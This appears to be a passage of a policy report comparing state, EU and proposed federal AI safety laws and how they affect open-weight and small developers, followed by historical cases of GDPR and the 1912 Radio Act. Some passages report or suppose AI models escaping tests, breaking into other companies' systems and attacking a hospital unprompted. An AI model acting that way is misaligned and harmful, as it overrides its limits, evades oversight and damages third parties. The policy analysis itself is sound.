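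California has chosen a voluntary system that resembles the private governance Dean Ball proposed. A 2026 law, SB 813, lets the state approve private auditors, called independent verification organizations. A developer that passes an audit can cite it in court if sued over harm, but the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). This legal benefit is much smaller than the protection from lawsuits Ball wanted to offer, so fewer companies may volunteer. The smaller benefit also gives a certified large company less of an advantage over a small one that can't afford the audit.

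The voluntary period might be short. In September, Governor Newsom told state agencies to recommend whether to make independent verification mandatory.

### Lower thresholds in Europe

The EU Act has no revenue threshold, and its compute thresholds are much lower. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Its provider must write technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

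The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk." The provider must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also place a smaller model in this category. CSIS notes that the EU covers more models than any of the states do, and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

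A developer that publishes its weights under a free and open-source license doesn't have to write the technical documentation or supply information to other businesses, but it still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. The exemption doesn't cover models in the systemic-risk category, where open release is most controversial.

A small company can easily reach the EU's lower threshold. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, training with 10^23 operations would take 100 such chips about 29 days and cost about $208,000. Reaching the states' threshold would cost a thousand times as much, or about $208 million.

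### Four developers

**A student fine-tuning a downloaded model** has no duties under any of these laws, even if the student publishes the result. One of the chips in that example would need almost 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. In the EU, someone who modifies a model normally becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Reaching a third for a model trained with 10^25 operations would take the student's chip about 264 years.

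**A 12-person startup** that adapts an open model is in the same position, even if it sells the result. If it spent $208,000 or more to train its own language model, it would have four basic duties under EU law, or two if it released the model openly. It would have no duties under the state laws.

**A well-funded open-weight developer** is the hardest case. One that had raised $2 billion, earned $100 million a year and published a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have only the light duties in all three states, because investment doesn't count as revenue. It wouldn't need a safety framework, an audit or an ownership filing. Publishing the weights would require the short report, because making a model available for copying or modification counts as deploying it. The developer would also have to report incidents it discovered, but it wouldn't have to track every copy.

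The EU AI Act would allow this developer to release its model openly, but the developer would have to meet the full set of duties, as OpenAI does, without being able to monitor or withdraw downloaded copies. If its revenue passed $500 million, the heavier state duties would also apply. Those duties wouldn't require it to be able to shut down downloaded copies. SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability for copies under the developer's control.

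**A leading closed developer** with billions in revenue has every duty described here. In California, these are the framework, the longer reports, the summaries of internal risks and an anonymous channel for worried employees. New York will add its filing and fees in January, and Illinois will add its annual audit in 2028. In the EU, the developer has all the systemic-risk duties.

The state laws mostly don't bind companies that only host models. They define a developer as a company that trains models, so a cloud company that offers someone else's open model isn't one. New York and Illinois do impose a fine of $1,000 a day on "any person" who operates a "large frontier model" without a current filing, and neither law defines "large frontier model". The fine probably doesn't apply to hosts, since only large developers have to file, but a cautious host would want written confirmation.

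### Where the thresholds misfire

Training compute is an imperfect measure of what a model can do. Suppose a laboratory found a more efficient method and built one of the most capable models in the world with 8 × 10^25 operations. Most duties in the state laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so California would not require the laboratory to publish a transparency report when it released the model. The EU's full set of duties would apply, because its threshold is 10^25.

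The states count computing used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer can't avoid the threshold by dividing training into stages. Their laws don't mention computing used to produce synthetic training data, which the EU Act counts. A developer could therefore use a lot of computing to generate excellent data with one model, then use that data to train a smaller model that stays below the state threshold.

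In California and New York, two companies can also create a frontier model without either counting as a frontier developer. Suppose one company uses 9 × 10^25 operations to train an open model, and another uses 4 × 10^25 more to train it further. The total of 1.3 × 10^26 makes the result a frontier model. But both states define a frontier developer by the computing that "the person has used," and neither company used enough. The version of the Illinois bill that passed the state Senate leaves out those words, so the second company would have a weaker argument there that it isn't a frontier developer. In the EU, the second company would become a provider because it used more than a third of the original amount.

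A fixed threshold also covers more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halved every two years, the $208 million training run would cost $6.5 million in ten years. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that an overly broad definition would put unnecessary regulation on relatively benign models.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, which would have been faster but would also have given companies an official to lobby. According to the law's preamble, smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks, and new legislation might then be necessary, so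 startups can't count on staying exempt.

Revenue is an imperfect measure too. A retailer with $600 million in sales that trained one frontier model would have the heavier duties, while the well-funded open-weight developer described above would not. Lawmakers accepted this weakness because a revenue threshold is easy to check and spares most startups.

### How the laws treat governments

The claim that safety rules spare governments is largely true of these laws. The EU Act doesn't apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, including those of private contractors. However, a company that also sells the same model to the public keeps its ordinary duties, and a public authority that develops a general-purpose model for civilian use can be a provider under the Act.

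The state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic risks that developers must assess. A developer therefore doesn't have to consider what might happen if the US military lawfully used its model in a disastrous way. California's law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

New York and Illinois define a "person" with a list that ends in "any other nongovernmental organization," so their laws apparently don't cover a government agency that trains its own model. California's law has no such definition. New York also exempts its colleges and universities when they do academic research, as well as Empire AI, a state-supported computing consortium.

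Some of these exclusions may come from limits on lawmakers' authority rather than from fear of AI or lobbying. American states have little power to regulate the federal government, and the EU's treaties leave national security to its members. But those limits don't explain why New York and Illinois left out their own agencies. People who worry about concentrated power have good reason to object to that omission, because a state police force could misuse a powerful model without causing anything the law defines as a catastrophe.

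### Costs and withheld releases

The laws don't specify what compliance costs, but their penalties suggest that smaller companies will notice it most. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, and far less for the leading laboratories. The EU's penalties could be much harsher for small companies. A provider with €10 million in revenue could in theory be fined €15 million, although the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

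Startups that don't train models could still be affected. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) argues that rules for the largest models also affect the startups that build on them. Engine is an advocacy group for startups, but its point is reasonable.

The obvious sign that these laws restrict access would be a company withholding a model because of one of them. In California, the major restrictions on Anthropic's models in 2026 had other causes. The company chose to limit access to Mythos Preview in April, and it switched off two models in June because of a federal order.

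In July 2024, Meta said it would not release its next multimodal Llama models in the EU because the regulatory environment was unpredictable. Its dispute with regulators was mainly about training on personal data, and the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models would not take effect for another year. The episode shows that European regulation can deprive people of access to an open model, but it is not evidence that the AI Act has done so.

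The Commission's guidelines could make a similar exclusion worse for small companies. If a developer clearly bars its model from the European market, a business that still builds the model into a product there can become the model's provider. A startup that did this would take on duties the original developer had avoided.

### How open-source developers changed a California bill

Small developers can sometimes get a badly fitting rule changed. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) describes the case of California's Digital Age Assurance Act, a 2025 child-safety law that requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age during account setup and pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do this fairly easily, but volunteers maintain many versions of Linux, a free operating system, and some versions have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people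 who had merely contributed code to a larger product responsible for compliance.

Open-source organizations, developers and users explained these problems to legislators, who revised the text. The revision excluded anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a license that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. It also made clear that the law covered complete consumer products, not the software components inside them. Colorado took a similar approach.

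Slater thinks developers of open models should still be regulated, but he argues that each party's duties should match what it knows and controls. An AI safety law written this way could require an open-weight developer to test its model before release but not to monitor copies on other people's computers.

The exemption was easier to make for age checks than it would be for dangerous AI models. If one version of Linux doesn't ask for a user's age, the harm is limited, and Apple and Microsoft still have to ask. A similar exemption for every open model could exclude the models that most need testing.

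Slater also warns that such changes require people who understand both the technology and the legislative process, and that open-source communities don't have enough of them. Someone has to notice that a bill assumes one company controls the software and suggest better wording before the vote. Google can pay full-time staff to do this, while a volunteer project may learn about the bill only after it passes.

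Even governments and research groups have few such specialists to draw on, and those specialists change employers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, says that California still has to decide which companies the policy should cover. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports. Ball, who advised them, now works at OpenAI.

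## What would the bills before Congress do to open-weight models and small developers?

Congress had not passed a safety law for frontier models by early December 2026, but the proposals before it had become much stricter since June. The main House draft in June relied on disclosure and audits, and would have suspended many state laws. By December, the three most serious bills would all let the government block a dangerous model, and none would override stronger state laws. This change matters most to open-weight developers because they can't recall a model that the government later rejects.

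### From the June draft to the December bills

On June 4, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. According to ArcaMax, it would have made frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue publish safety frameworks. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* lists the other main duties as reporting on tests, notifying regulators of serious incidents, and undergoing reviews by licensed private auditors known as independent verification organizations. McGuireWoods, a law firm, told clients that most companies that only use AI would have no such duties.

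For three years, the draft would also have preempted state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* adds that states could have kept their general laws and their rules for models already in use, such as those for companion chatbots, but might have lost their laws on frontier developers. Because those frontier laws already exempt small developers from the heavy duties, small developers would have gained little and most of the relief would have gone to the largest companies.

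Safety advocates liked the draft's other provisions better than its preemption clause. Bullock (*Congress Should Do Something*, 2026) called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought the clause made it harmful on balance. Industry, civil society and labor groups all opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers didn't expect the draft to get out of committee.

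On July 23, seven weeks after the draft, Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced its part about frontier safety as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes that as fast for Congress on any subject.

In the Senate, John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. According to a Reuters report summarized in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), the bill would have given developers of the most advanced models a legal duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also have let the government block an unsafe model, let the company challenge that decision in court, and overridden state AI laws. The senators disagreed about who should test the models. On September 16, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*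 that there was almost no chance of action before the midterms, and on October 9 Hashim and Irwin described the senators as far from a deal.

The three leading bills by December were the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan had revised, though without Obernolte's formal support; the SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had released in draft; and the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff had announced. Hashim and colleagues compared these three, and the table also includes the earlier proposals.

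| Proposal | Control over release | Who tests or audits | State laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Disclosure and audits | Licensed private auditors; federal testing is voluntary | Three-year preemption of laws on model development | Draft from June; its frontier-safety part became the FRONTIER Act |
| Senate talks | Government could block a model, subject to court challenge | Not agreed | Overridden | No deal as of October 9 |
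| FRONTIER Act, revised | Government could block a model | Licensed private auditors | Stronger laws survive | Not passed; no Republican formally on the revised bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Federal standards, and government could block a model | Government evaluators inside companies | Stronger laws survive | Bipartisan discussion draft released December 2 |
| MONITOR Act | Approval required before release | Independent verification organizations | Stronger laws survive | Announced December 3 |

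The dates for SAFE and MONITOR come from news releases carried by Targeted News Service. Senators Brian Schatz, Mark Warner and Andy Kim also have a bill. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump could still veto what they pass.

### Who would count as a large developer

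The July version of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) shows how lawmakers might use size to decide who has which duties. Trahan's revision may differ in its details.

A company would be a frontier developer if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the state laws. It would be a *large* frontier developer if it had also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development during the previous three years. Large frontier developers would have to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an outside auditor every year. A *very large* frontier developer is one that has had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI over the same period. A licensed verification organization would assess whether very large developers were controlling catastrophic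 risk well enough.

These tests would fix two of the problems with the states' revenue threshold. The imaginary open-weight developer that had raised $2 billion and earned $100 million a year has only light duties in California, New York and Illinois. If it had spent half its money on AI within three years, the July bill would require it to have a framework and annual audits. The retailer with $600 million in sales and one frontier model has the heavier duties in those states, but it would avoid them under the July bill unless it had spent $1 billion on AI.

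A company counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and spending tests. A laboratory that spent $5 billion from a rich backer and gave its models away could earn less than $50 million in three years and never need a framework. This would protect open-weight developers that make little money, regardless of how dangerous their models are.

The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would keep ordinary models from coming under the law as computing got cheaper. But if someone found a way to train a dangerous model with much less computing, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

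The July bill's definition of a frontier model could cause trouble for people who adapt open models, because it adds the computing used for fine-tuning to the computing used for the original training. If a student slightly modified a downloaded frontier model, the result would also be a frontier model. California avoids treating the student as a frontier developer by counting only the computing that "the person has used." The July bill lacks those words, so a regulator might argue that the student had trained a frontier model. The student's spending would be far below the threshold for a framework or an audit, but copying California's wording would remove the doubt about the student's status.

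### Could an open-weight developer comply?

An open-weight developer could probably meet most of the duties in the July bill, such as writing a framework, testing its model before release and letting an auditor check its work. The framework would have to explain how the developer protected "nonpublic model weights" from theft. Because this requirement covers only nonpublic weights, it would not ban publishing weights. Releasing a previously closed model's weights could count as a substantial modification, which would require the developer to assess the risks again.

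Two other clauses fit open models less well. One, in the July bill, counts unauthorized changes to a frontier model's weights as critical safety incidents. Developers of open models normally authorize changes, since allowing them is much of the reason for publishing the weights. But if a license forbids removing the safeguards and thousands of people remove them anyway, the clause, read literally, could make every stripped copy a safety incident. Congress could avoid this by limiting the clause to weights the developer still holds.

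The other clause, on marginal risk, would let a developer assessing catastrophic risk ignore information that was already public, but only if people could get it from a source other than an AI foundation model. An American company therefore couldn't use this exclusion by showing that a Chinese open model already gave the same information. But elsewhere the July bill counts help with weapons as a catastrophic risk only if that help is "not publicly available," and anyone can download the Chinese model, so the company could argue that the help was already public. If regulators rejected that argument, they might stop an American release that added almost no danger.

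The July bill's overall standard is fairly favorable to open weights. Very large developers would have to reduce a model's catastrophic risk enough that its benefits outweigh the risk, and an auditor could count the research and competition made possible by an open release among those benefits.

The auditors would have a reason to be strict, though. A verification organization could lose its license if a model it had approved did not adequately control catastrophic risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This is a sensible defense against lax auditors, but it also makes open models riskier to approve, because a company has a better chance of repairing a missed flaw before anyone gets hurt if the model is closed. The effect would be greatest for very large companies that publish weights, and startups that build on their models could be affected indirectly.

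A bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran could be much harder on open models. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's office (*REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI*, 2026). *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the government could also order a risky model shut down or restricted. If the duty covered downloaded copies, it would ban open release of these systems. If it covered only copies under the developer's control, as California's SB 1047 did, open-weight developers could comply. The wording matters even if this bill fails, because Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House committee that handles most technology bills, endorsed a kill switch for rogue models in October.

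### Why approval is harder for open models

Disclosure rules apply to open and closed developers in almost the same way. An approval rule requires developers to show that a model will be safe after release, which is harder with open weights because nobody can recall them.

As an invented example, suppose a model has a 2% chance of a hidden flaw that would cause $100 million in damage for each month the model stays in use. If the developer of a closed model would find the flaw and withdraw the model after a month, the expected damage is $2 million. If an open copy would stay in use for two years and cause damage at the same rate, the expected damage is $48 million. A regulator who expected $20 million in benefits from either version would approve the closed one and refuse the open one, even without favoring large companies. In practice, the monthly damage might fall as potential victims protected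 themselves, which would narrow the difference.

Delay adds to the burden, especially for developers that publish weights, because they usually can't make a partial release. A closed developer can give a few trusted customers access, and charge them for it, while it works with the regulator.

A size threshold can exempt small developers from waiting for approval. But if Amazon stops publishing its open models because approval takes too long, small developers who adapt those models will have to find others, perhaps Chinese ones.

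### Would SAFE require permission to publish?

Jacob Robinson, a critic of the SAFE AI Act draft, says it would require federal permission to publish models and make developers liable for versions that other people fine-tune. His claim about permission overstates the draft's legal requirements but is closer to accurate about its practical effect.

Hashim and colleagues identify MONITOR as the bill that would require approval before release. Under SAFE, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

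Legally, a developer that heard nothing from the government could publish a model under SAFE but not under MONITOR. But SAFE puts testing before release, so a developer could have to wait for the evaluators even if nobody in government objected. If tests took months, this would be little different in practice from needing a license. A deadline after which the developer could publish even if the tests weren't finished would preserve the difference between the two bills.

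The charge is also too broad if it refers to all models. SAFE's sponsors describe it as a law for frontier AI, so it shouldn't apply to someone publishing an ordinary small model. It is less clear whether it would apply to a startup that fine-tunes a frontier model, and such a startup needs a definition that clearly excludes it.

How long developers would wait depends on the staff available. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about an OpenAI proposal for checks before release, which would have real force only if CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, had enough staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that with only about five frontier laboratories, government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. Under MONITOR, a shortage of qualified auditors could create a queue,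 and a small laboratory might have trouble getting an audit if the largest companies booked auditors months ahead.

SAFE would also give CAISI a power that could affect competition more than the bill's tests. CAISI could make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grew, or the resources used to develop them. The aim is to stop AI development from accelerating out of control. But a company that is behind has to improve faster than the leader to catch up. If the leader scored 100 on a measure of capability and its challenger 50, and both could improve by at most 20% a year, the gap would grow from 50 to 60 in the first year. The limits could therefore keep the leaders ahead, unless CAISI applied them only to the leaders or set a ceiling on capability for every company.

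### Who pays for what a modified copy does?

Hashim and colleagues report that SAFE would hold developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. For example, a developer would be liable if its AI agent broke into another company's systems while doing a harmless task for a user. It is less clear whether the developer would be liable if a criminal ordered the same break-in, because that action would be intended.

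Robinson's charge about fine-tuned versions depends on whether the law treats them as the original developer's own models. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model, a startup trains it further to manage computer networks, and the startup's version attacks a hospital without instructions. Robinson is right if the law treats that version as the laboratory's model and wrong if it treats it as the startup's, though the startup may then owe more than it can pay. Hashim and colleagues don't specify in their summary whose model it would be, so Robinson has identified a serious risk without establishing that the draft creates it.

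The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* describes a 2025 liability bill that counts anyone who "substantially modifies" an AI product as a developer, even for personal use. That definition would cover a startup that substantially modifies a laboratory's model, but it doesn't clearly release the laboratory, which also counts as a developer because it designed the original. Dean Ball drafted a clearer rule in a model statute. It makes whoever fine-tunes a model the developer "of that fine-tuned model," which separates the two products and suggests that each party should answer for its own.

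Liability for modified copies is especially hard on open-weight developers because they can't charge for the risk or control it. Suppose 10,000 businesses use a model and their uses cause $10 million in damage a year. A closed developer liable for that damage could charge each customer $1,000 more to cover it. If 1% of customers caused half the damage, it could cut them off and owe only $5 million. An open-weight developer would owe the same $10 million, but it might have no revenue from the businesses that downloaded its model and couldn't cut any of them off.

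Exempting small developers from liability would protect a volunteer who published a model, but someone would still have to pay for the damage. If the original developer pays, large companies have a reason to stop publishing weights. If the person who modified the model pays, small firms carry a risk they may not understand, since they didn't train the original. If neither pays, the hospital does. Ball's approach seems the fairest starting point, with an exception for harm caused by a flaw already present in the original model. But proving where a flaw came from would be expensive, and a large laboratory could afford better experts than a startup.

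Members of Congress have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Senator Cynthia Lummis's *RISE Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would give certain developers immunity from civil lawsuits.

### Government models

The July FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as the state laws do. Its definitions cover models that companies offer or use in commerce, so a model a federal agency built for its own use might fall outside them.

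SAFE would give government evaluators access to the strongest models before their public release, and the same department could block that release. That access would make the tests much better, but anyone who fears an alliance between the government and a few laboratories would want strict limits on how else officials could use it. Those limits would have to bind security agencies as well as the Commerce Department.

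### The sponsors' reasons

The sponsors mostly point to recent incidents and companies' freedom to set their own rules. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Sara Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other businesses. She also mentioned that Americans are worried about AI. Maloy, the one Republican sponsor, said developers should have to show "they've done their homework" before a powerful system goes into wide use, and that Utah should be free to add its own safeguards.

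Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, drew a lesson from social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves. He welcomed the largest companies' requests for regulation, and he liked the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted to require it of all of them. Without a size threshold, Google would meet that requirement far more easily than a laboratory with 40 employees.

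Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act stressed its limited scope. Obernolte said it focused on the largest developers and would give them clear rules, while Representative Scott Franklin said Congress shouldn't regulate every developer the same way, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes private verification, argued in a statement published by Capitol Releases that competing verifiers who answer for real results can keep up with AI in a way that fixed rules can't.

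None of these reasons is about keeping AI away from the public or protecting incumbents, but some of the remedies fit the incidents poorly. The break-ins Jacobs described involved closed companies' models, often during tests before release. Testing models before companies use them internally would address that problem directly. Requiring approval for public release would help less, and would burden open-weight developers more than the companies whose models escaped.

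### Too weak, or too late?

Many safety groups worry that Congress will do too little. In a September 16 letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked for, at a minimum, binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further (ARI 2026).

SAFE comes closest to meeting those demands. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves stronger state laws alone and relies on independent auditors, but it has no binding federal safety standards. The letter's signers would see that as its greatest weakness, but it is probably what small developers would like most about the bill. A standard written with closed models in mind might demand monitoring that an open-weight developer can't provide, whereas a framework lets the developer explain how it would control the risk another way.

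Hashim considers SAFE the strongest of the three bills but thinks its biggest problem is that it would take effect too slowly. Most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law, which would be August 2028 if Congress passed it in February 2027. If open models continue to lag by a few months, they would match Astra's hacking abilities more than a year before that. The July FRONTIER Act would have been somewhat faster, with frameworks and audits due a year after passage.

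SAFE's emergency power to halt a dangerous model would take effect almost immediately. An order could stop a closed model even after millions of people had begun using it, but for an open model it would have to come before the developer published the weights. Most of the bill's tests for finding the danger might not exist by then.

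## Who paid and who gained under earlier regulation?

AI safety laws are too new for anyone to measure who ends up paying for them, but earlier regulation has a longer record. Economists have studied how Europe's privacy law affected competition and how compliance costs vary with company size. Three American cases also show what happened when fear of radio interference, lead in toys or secret communication led to restrictions.

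### Web companies under Europe's privacy law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It limits how companies collect and share personal data, and regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide revenue.

In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) tested whether the law helped large companies. Throughout 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites and recorded which outside vendors each one used, for example to sell advertising or count visitors. They connected through a service that made them look like users in France, so the websites would apply EU rules.

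A week after the law took effect, the average website used 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5. Three-quarters of the drop happened within about two days of the deadline, which strongly suggests that the law caused it. Websites were more likely to keep the big vendors. Those that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

To measure concentration, Johnson and colleagues added up the squares of the vendors' market shares. On this scale, ten equal companies score 1,000 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The score for all vendors rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. Both scores are very low because the measure combines many different services. In advertising, the score rose by 25%, from 348 to 436. The market shares are shares of a shrinking total, so Google could have gained market share while losing customers.

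Smaller vendors may have lost business even if they could afford to comply. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites preferred large vendors because they offered better products or seemed legally safer. If so, cautious customers can concentrate a market even when no company has tried to raise its rivals' costs.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors and overall concentration were back near their starting levels, although advertising was still 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery is hard to interpret. Regulators didn't fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors once they saw that nobody was enforcing the law. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6% a year, so a return to the old level could hide a lasting loss. The law covers foreign websites with European users, so there was no clean comparison group. Johnson and colleagues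 also had no data on prices.

### The missing apps

The effect on mobile apps looked much larger. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when GDPR took effect. The number of available apps fell by about a third during 2018, and the rate of new app releases fell by 47.2%.

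The apps that disappeared had only about 3.3% of the market between them. Janßen and colleagues were more concerned about the apps that developers never launched. New apps' share of total use fell by 45.3%, nearly as much as their number. It would have fallen only slightly if developers had been able to predict which apps would succeed, because the law would then have discouraged mostly bad ones. Using an economic model, Janßen and colleagues estimated that the law would eventually reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32%.

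Kollnig and Binns (2022) replied in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?* that Google itself had removed many of the apps. Google had announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it was also removing apps without a privacy policy. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March 2018, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, had no comparable drop.

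This is a serious objection to the figure for disappearing apps. Janßen and colleagues found that apps requesting sensitive data were about twice as likely as others to disappear within a quarter. You would expect that if the GDPR were responsible, but Google's removal of apps without privacy policies could have produced the same pattern. The decline in new apps is better evidence because it also happened in Apple's store, though a general slowdown in the app business could partly explain it.

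Janßen and colleagues also couldn't find a part of the world that the law hadn't affected. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 38% to 50% of apps from six countries outside the EU. The study counts apps rather than companies, and a large company can own an app that hardly anyone uses, so the results don't show how much of the loss fell on small developers. But in a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's new requirements and costs.

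The benefits for privacy were modest, at least at first. *Before and after GDPR* (Kollnig, Binns and colleagues, 2021) examined nearly two million Android apps and found little change in tracking by outside companies, which remained concentrated in a few large firms. Janßen and colleagues found that about 44% of new apps asked for at least one sensitive permission, down from roughly 50%, though some of that decline had begun before the law. People also gained the right to see, correct and delete their data, but neither study tried to put a value on this.

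### Compliance costs by company size

*The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates what American firms spend on following government rules in general. It combines data on the jobs at each workplace with information about the tasks in each job to calculate how much of a firm's wage bill pays for compliance work. The average was between 1.34% and 3.33% from 2002 to 2014, depending on the measure. The total for 2014 was at least $239 billion.

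In the published version of their paper, Trebbi and Zhang report that firms with around 500 employees spent the largest share of their wages on compliance. That share was about 47% higher than the smallest firms' share and 18% higher than the largest firms', which implies that the largest firms spent a share about 25% higher than the smallest did. If compliance costs were mostly fixed, the smallest firms should have spent the largest share.

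The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business* lists the explanations Trebbi and his colleagues propose: fixed costs, rules that become stricter as firms grow, and uneven enforcement. Exemptions and lax enforcement could keep costs low for the smallest firms. A mid-sized firm no longer has those advantages, and it has fewer employees and sales than a large firm over which to spread its fixed costs. An AI company that has just passed $500 million in revenue would be in a similar position under the American state laws.

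The estimate leaves out payments to outside lawyers and accountants, which very small firms may rely on more. A summary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites surveys in which outside advisers accounted for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. More importantly, payroll data can't include companies that the rules deterred people from founding. The figures also combine many regulations, so some individual rules may still burden the smallest firms most.

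### Radio and the Titanic

In the early 1900s, Americans could build a radio transmitter of any power and use it on any wavelength. Amateurs, commercial companies and the Navy interfered with each other constantly. *From Free Privilege to Regulation* (Kruse, 2002) explains that several European navies could easily get control of radio because their governments already ran the telegraph and telephone, but the US Navy had to campaign for it.

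Congress passed the Radio Act in August 1912, four months after the Titanic sank. Howeth (1963), in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*, says that a Senate subcommittee had already finished its work on the bill and sent it forward before the ship sank. The United States was also about to join an international radio agreement that made legislation necessary. Howeth thinks the Titanic ensured that the bill passed, which gives public fear a smaller role than the usual account, found in the First Amendment Encyclopedia, that the disaster led to the law.

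The Navy gained a lot from *An Act to regulate radio communication* (U.S. Congress, 1912). Government stations didn't need a license, and private and commercial stations had to stay off wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 meters. At busy ports where interference was unavoidable, naval stations had the first 15 minutes of every hour to themselves. No new commercial shore station could open within 15 nautical miles of certain naval stations. In a war or public emergency, the president could close any private station or let the government take it over.

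Amateurs did worst. The law limited them to wavelengths of 200 meters or less and to one kilowatt of power, unless they got special permission. According to W2PA, a website on the history of amateur radio, most experts thought wavelengths that short were nearly useless. The first version of the bill had made no provision for amateurs. Gernsback (1912), who published a magazine for radio hobbyists, claimed to be the first to suggest giving them 200 meters. He had also asked for wavelengths of 1,000 meters and above, which Congress didn't grant.

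Commercial companies both gained and lost under the law. They no longer had to share ship wavelengths with amateurs, and their existing stations near naval bases could stay. Howeth lists the stricter limit on amateurs, 200 meters instead of 300, among the changes commercial interests wanted. They also got the time reserved for the Navy cut from 30 minutes an hour to 15. But American Marconi, a leading radio company, and two other companies had opposed the bill. The law required shore stations to exchange messages with any ship, regardless of who made its radio equipment. This hurt Marconi, which had tried to keep its network closed to competitors.

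American Marconi became dominant in 1912 mainly because it took over its bankrupt rival United Wireless after winning a patent case. The first three links of the chain fit this case fairly well, and the government gained the most. The fourth fits only partly because, although individuals lost access to the best wavelengths, the law wasn't the main reason the market became more concentrated.

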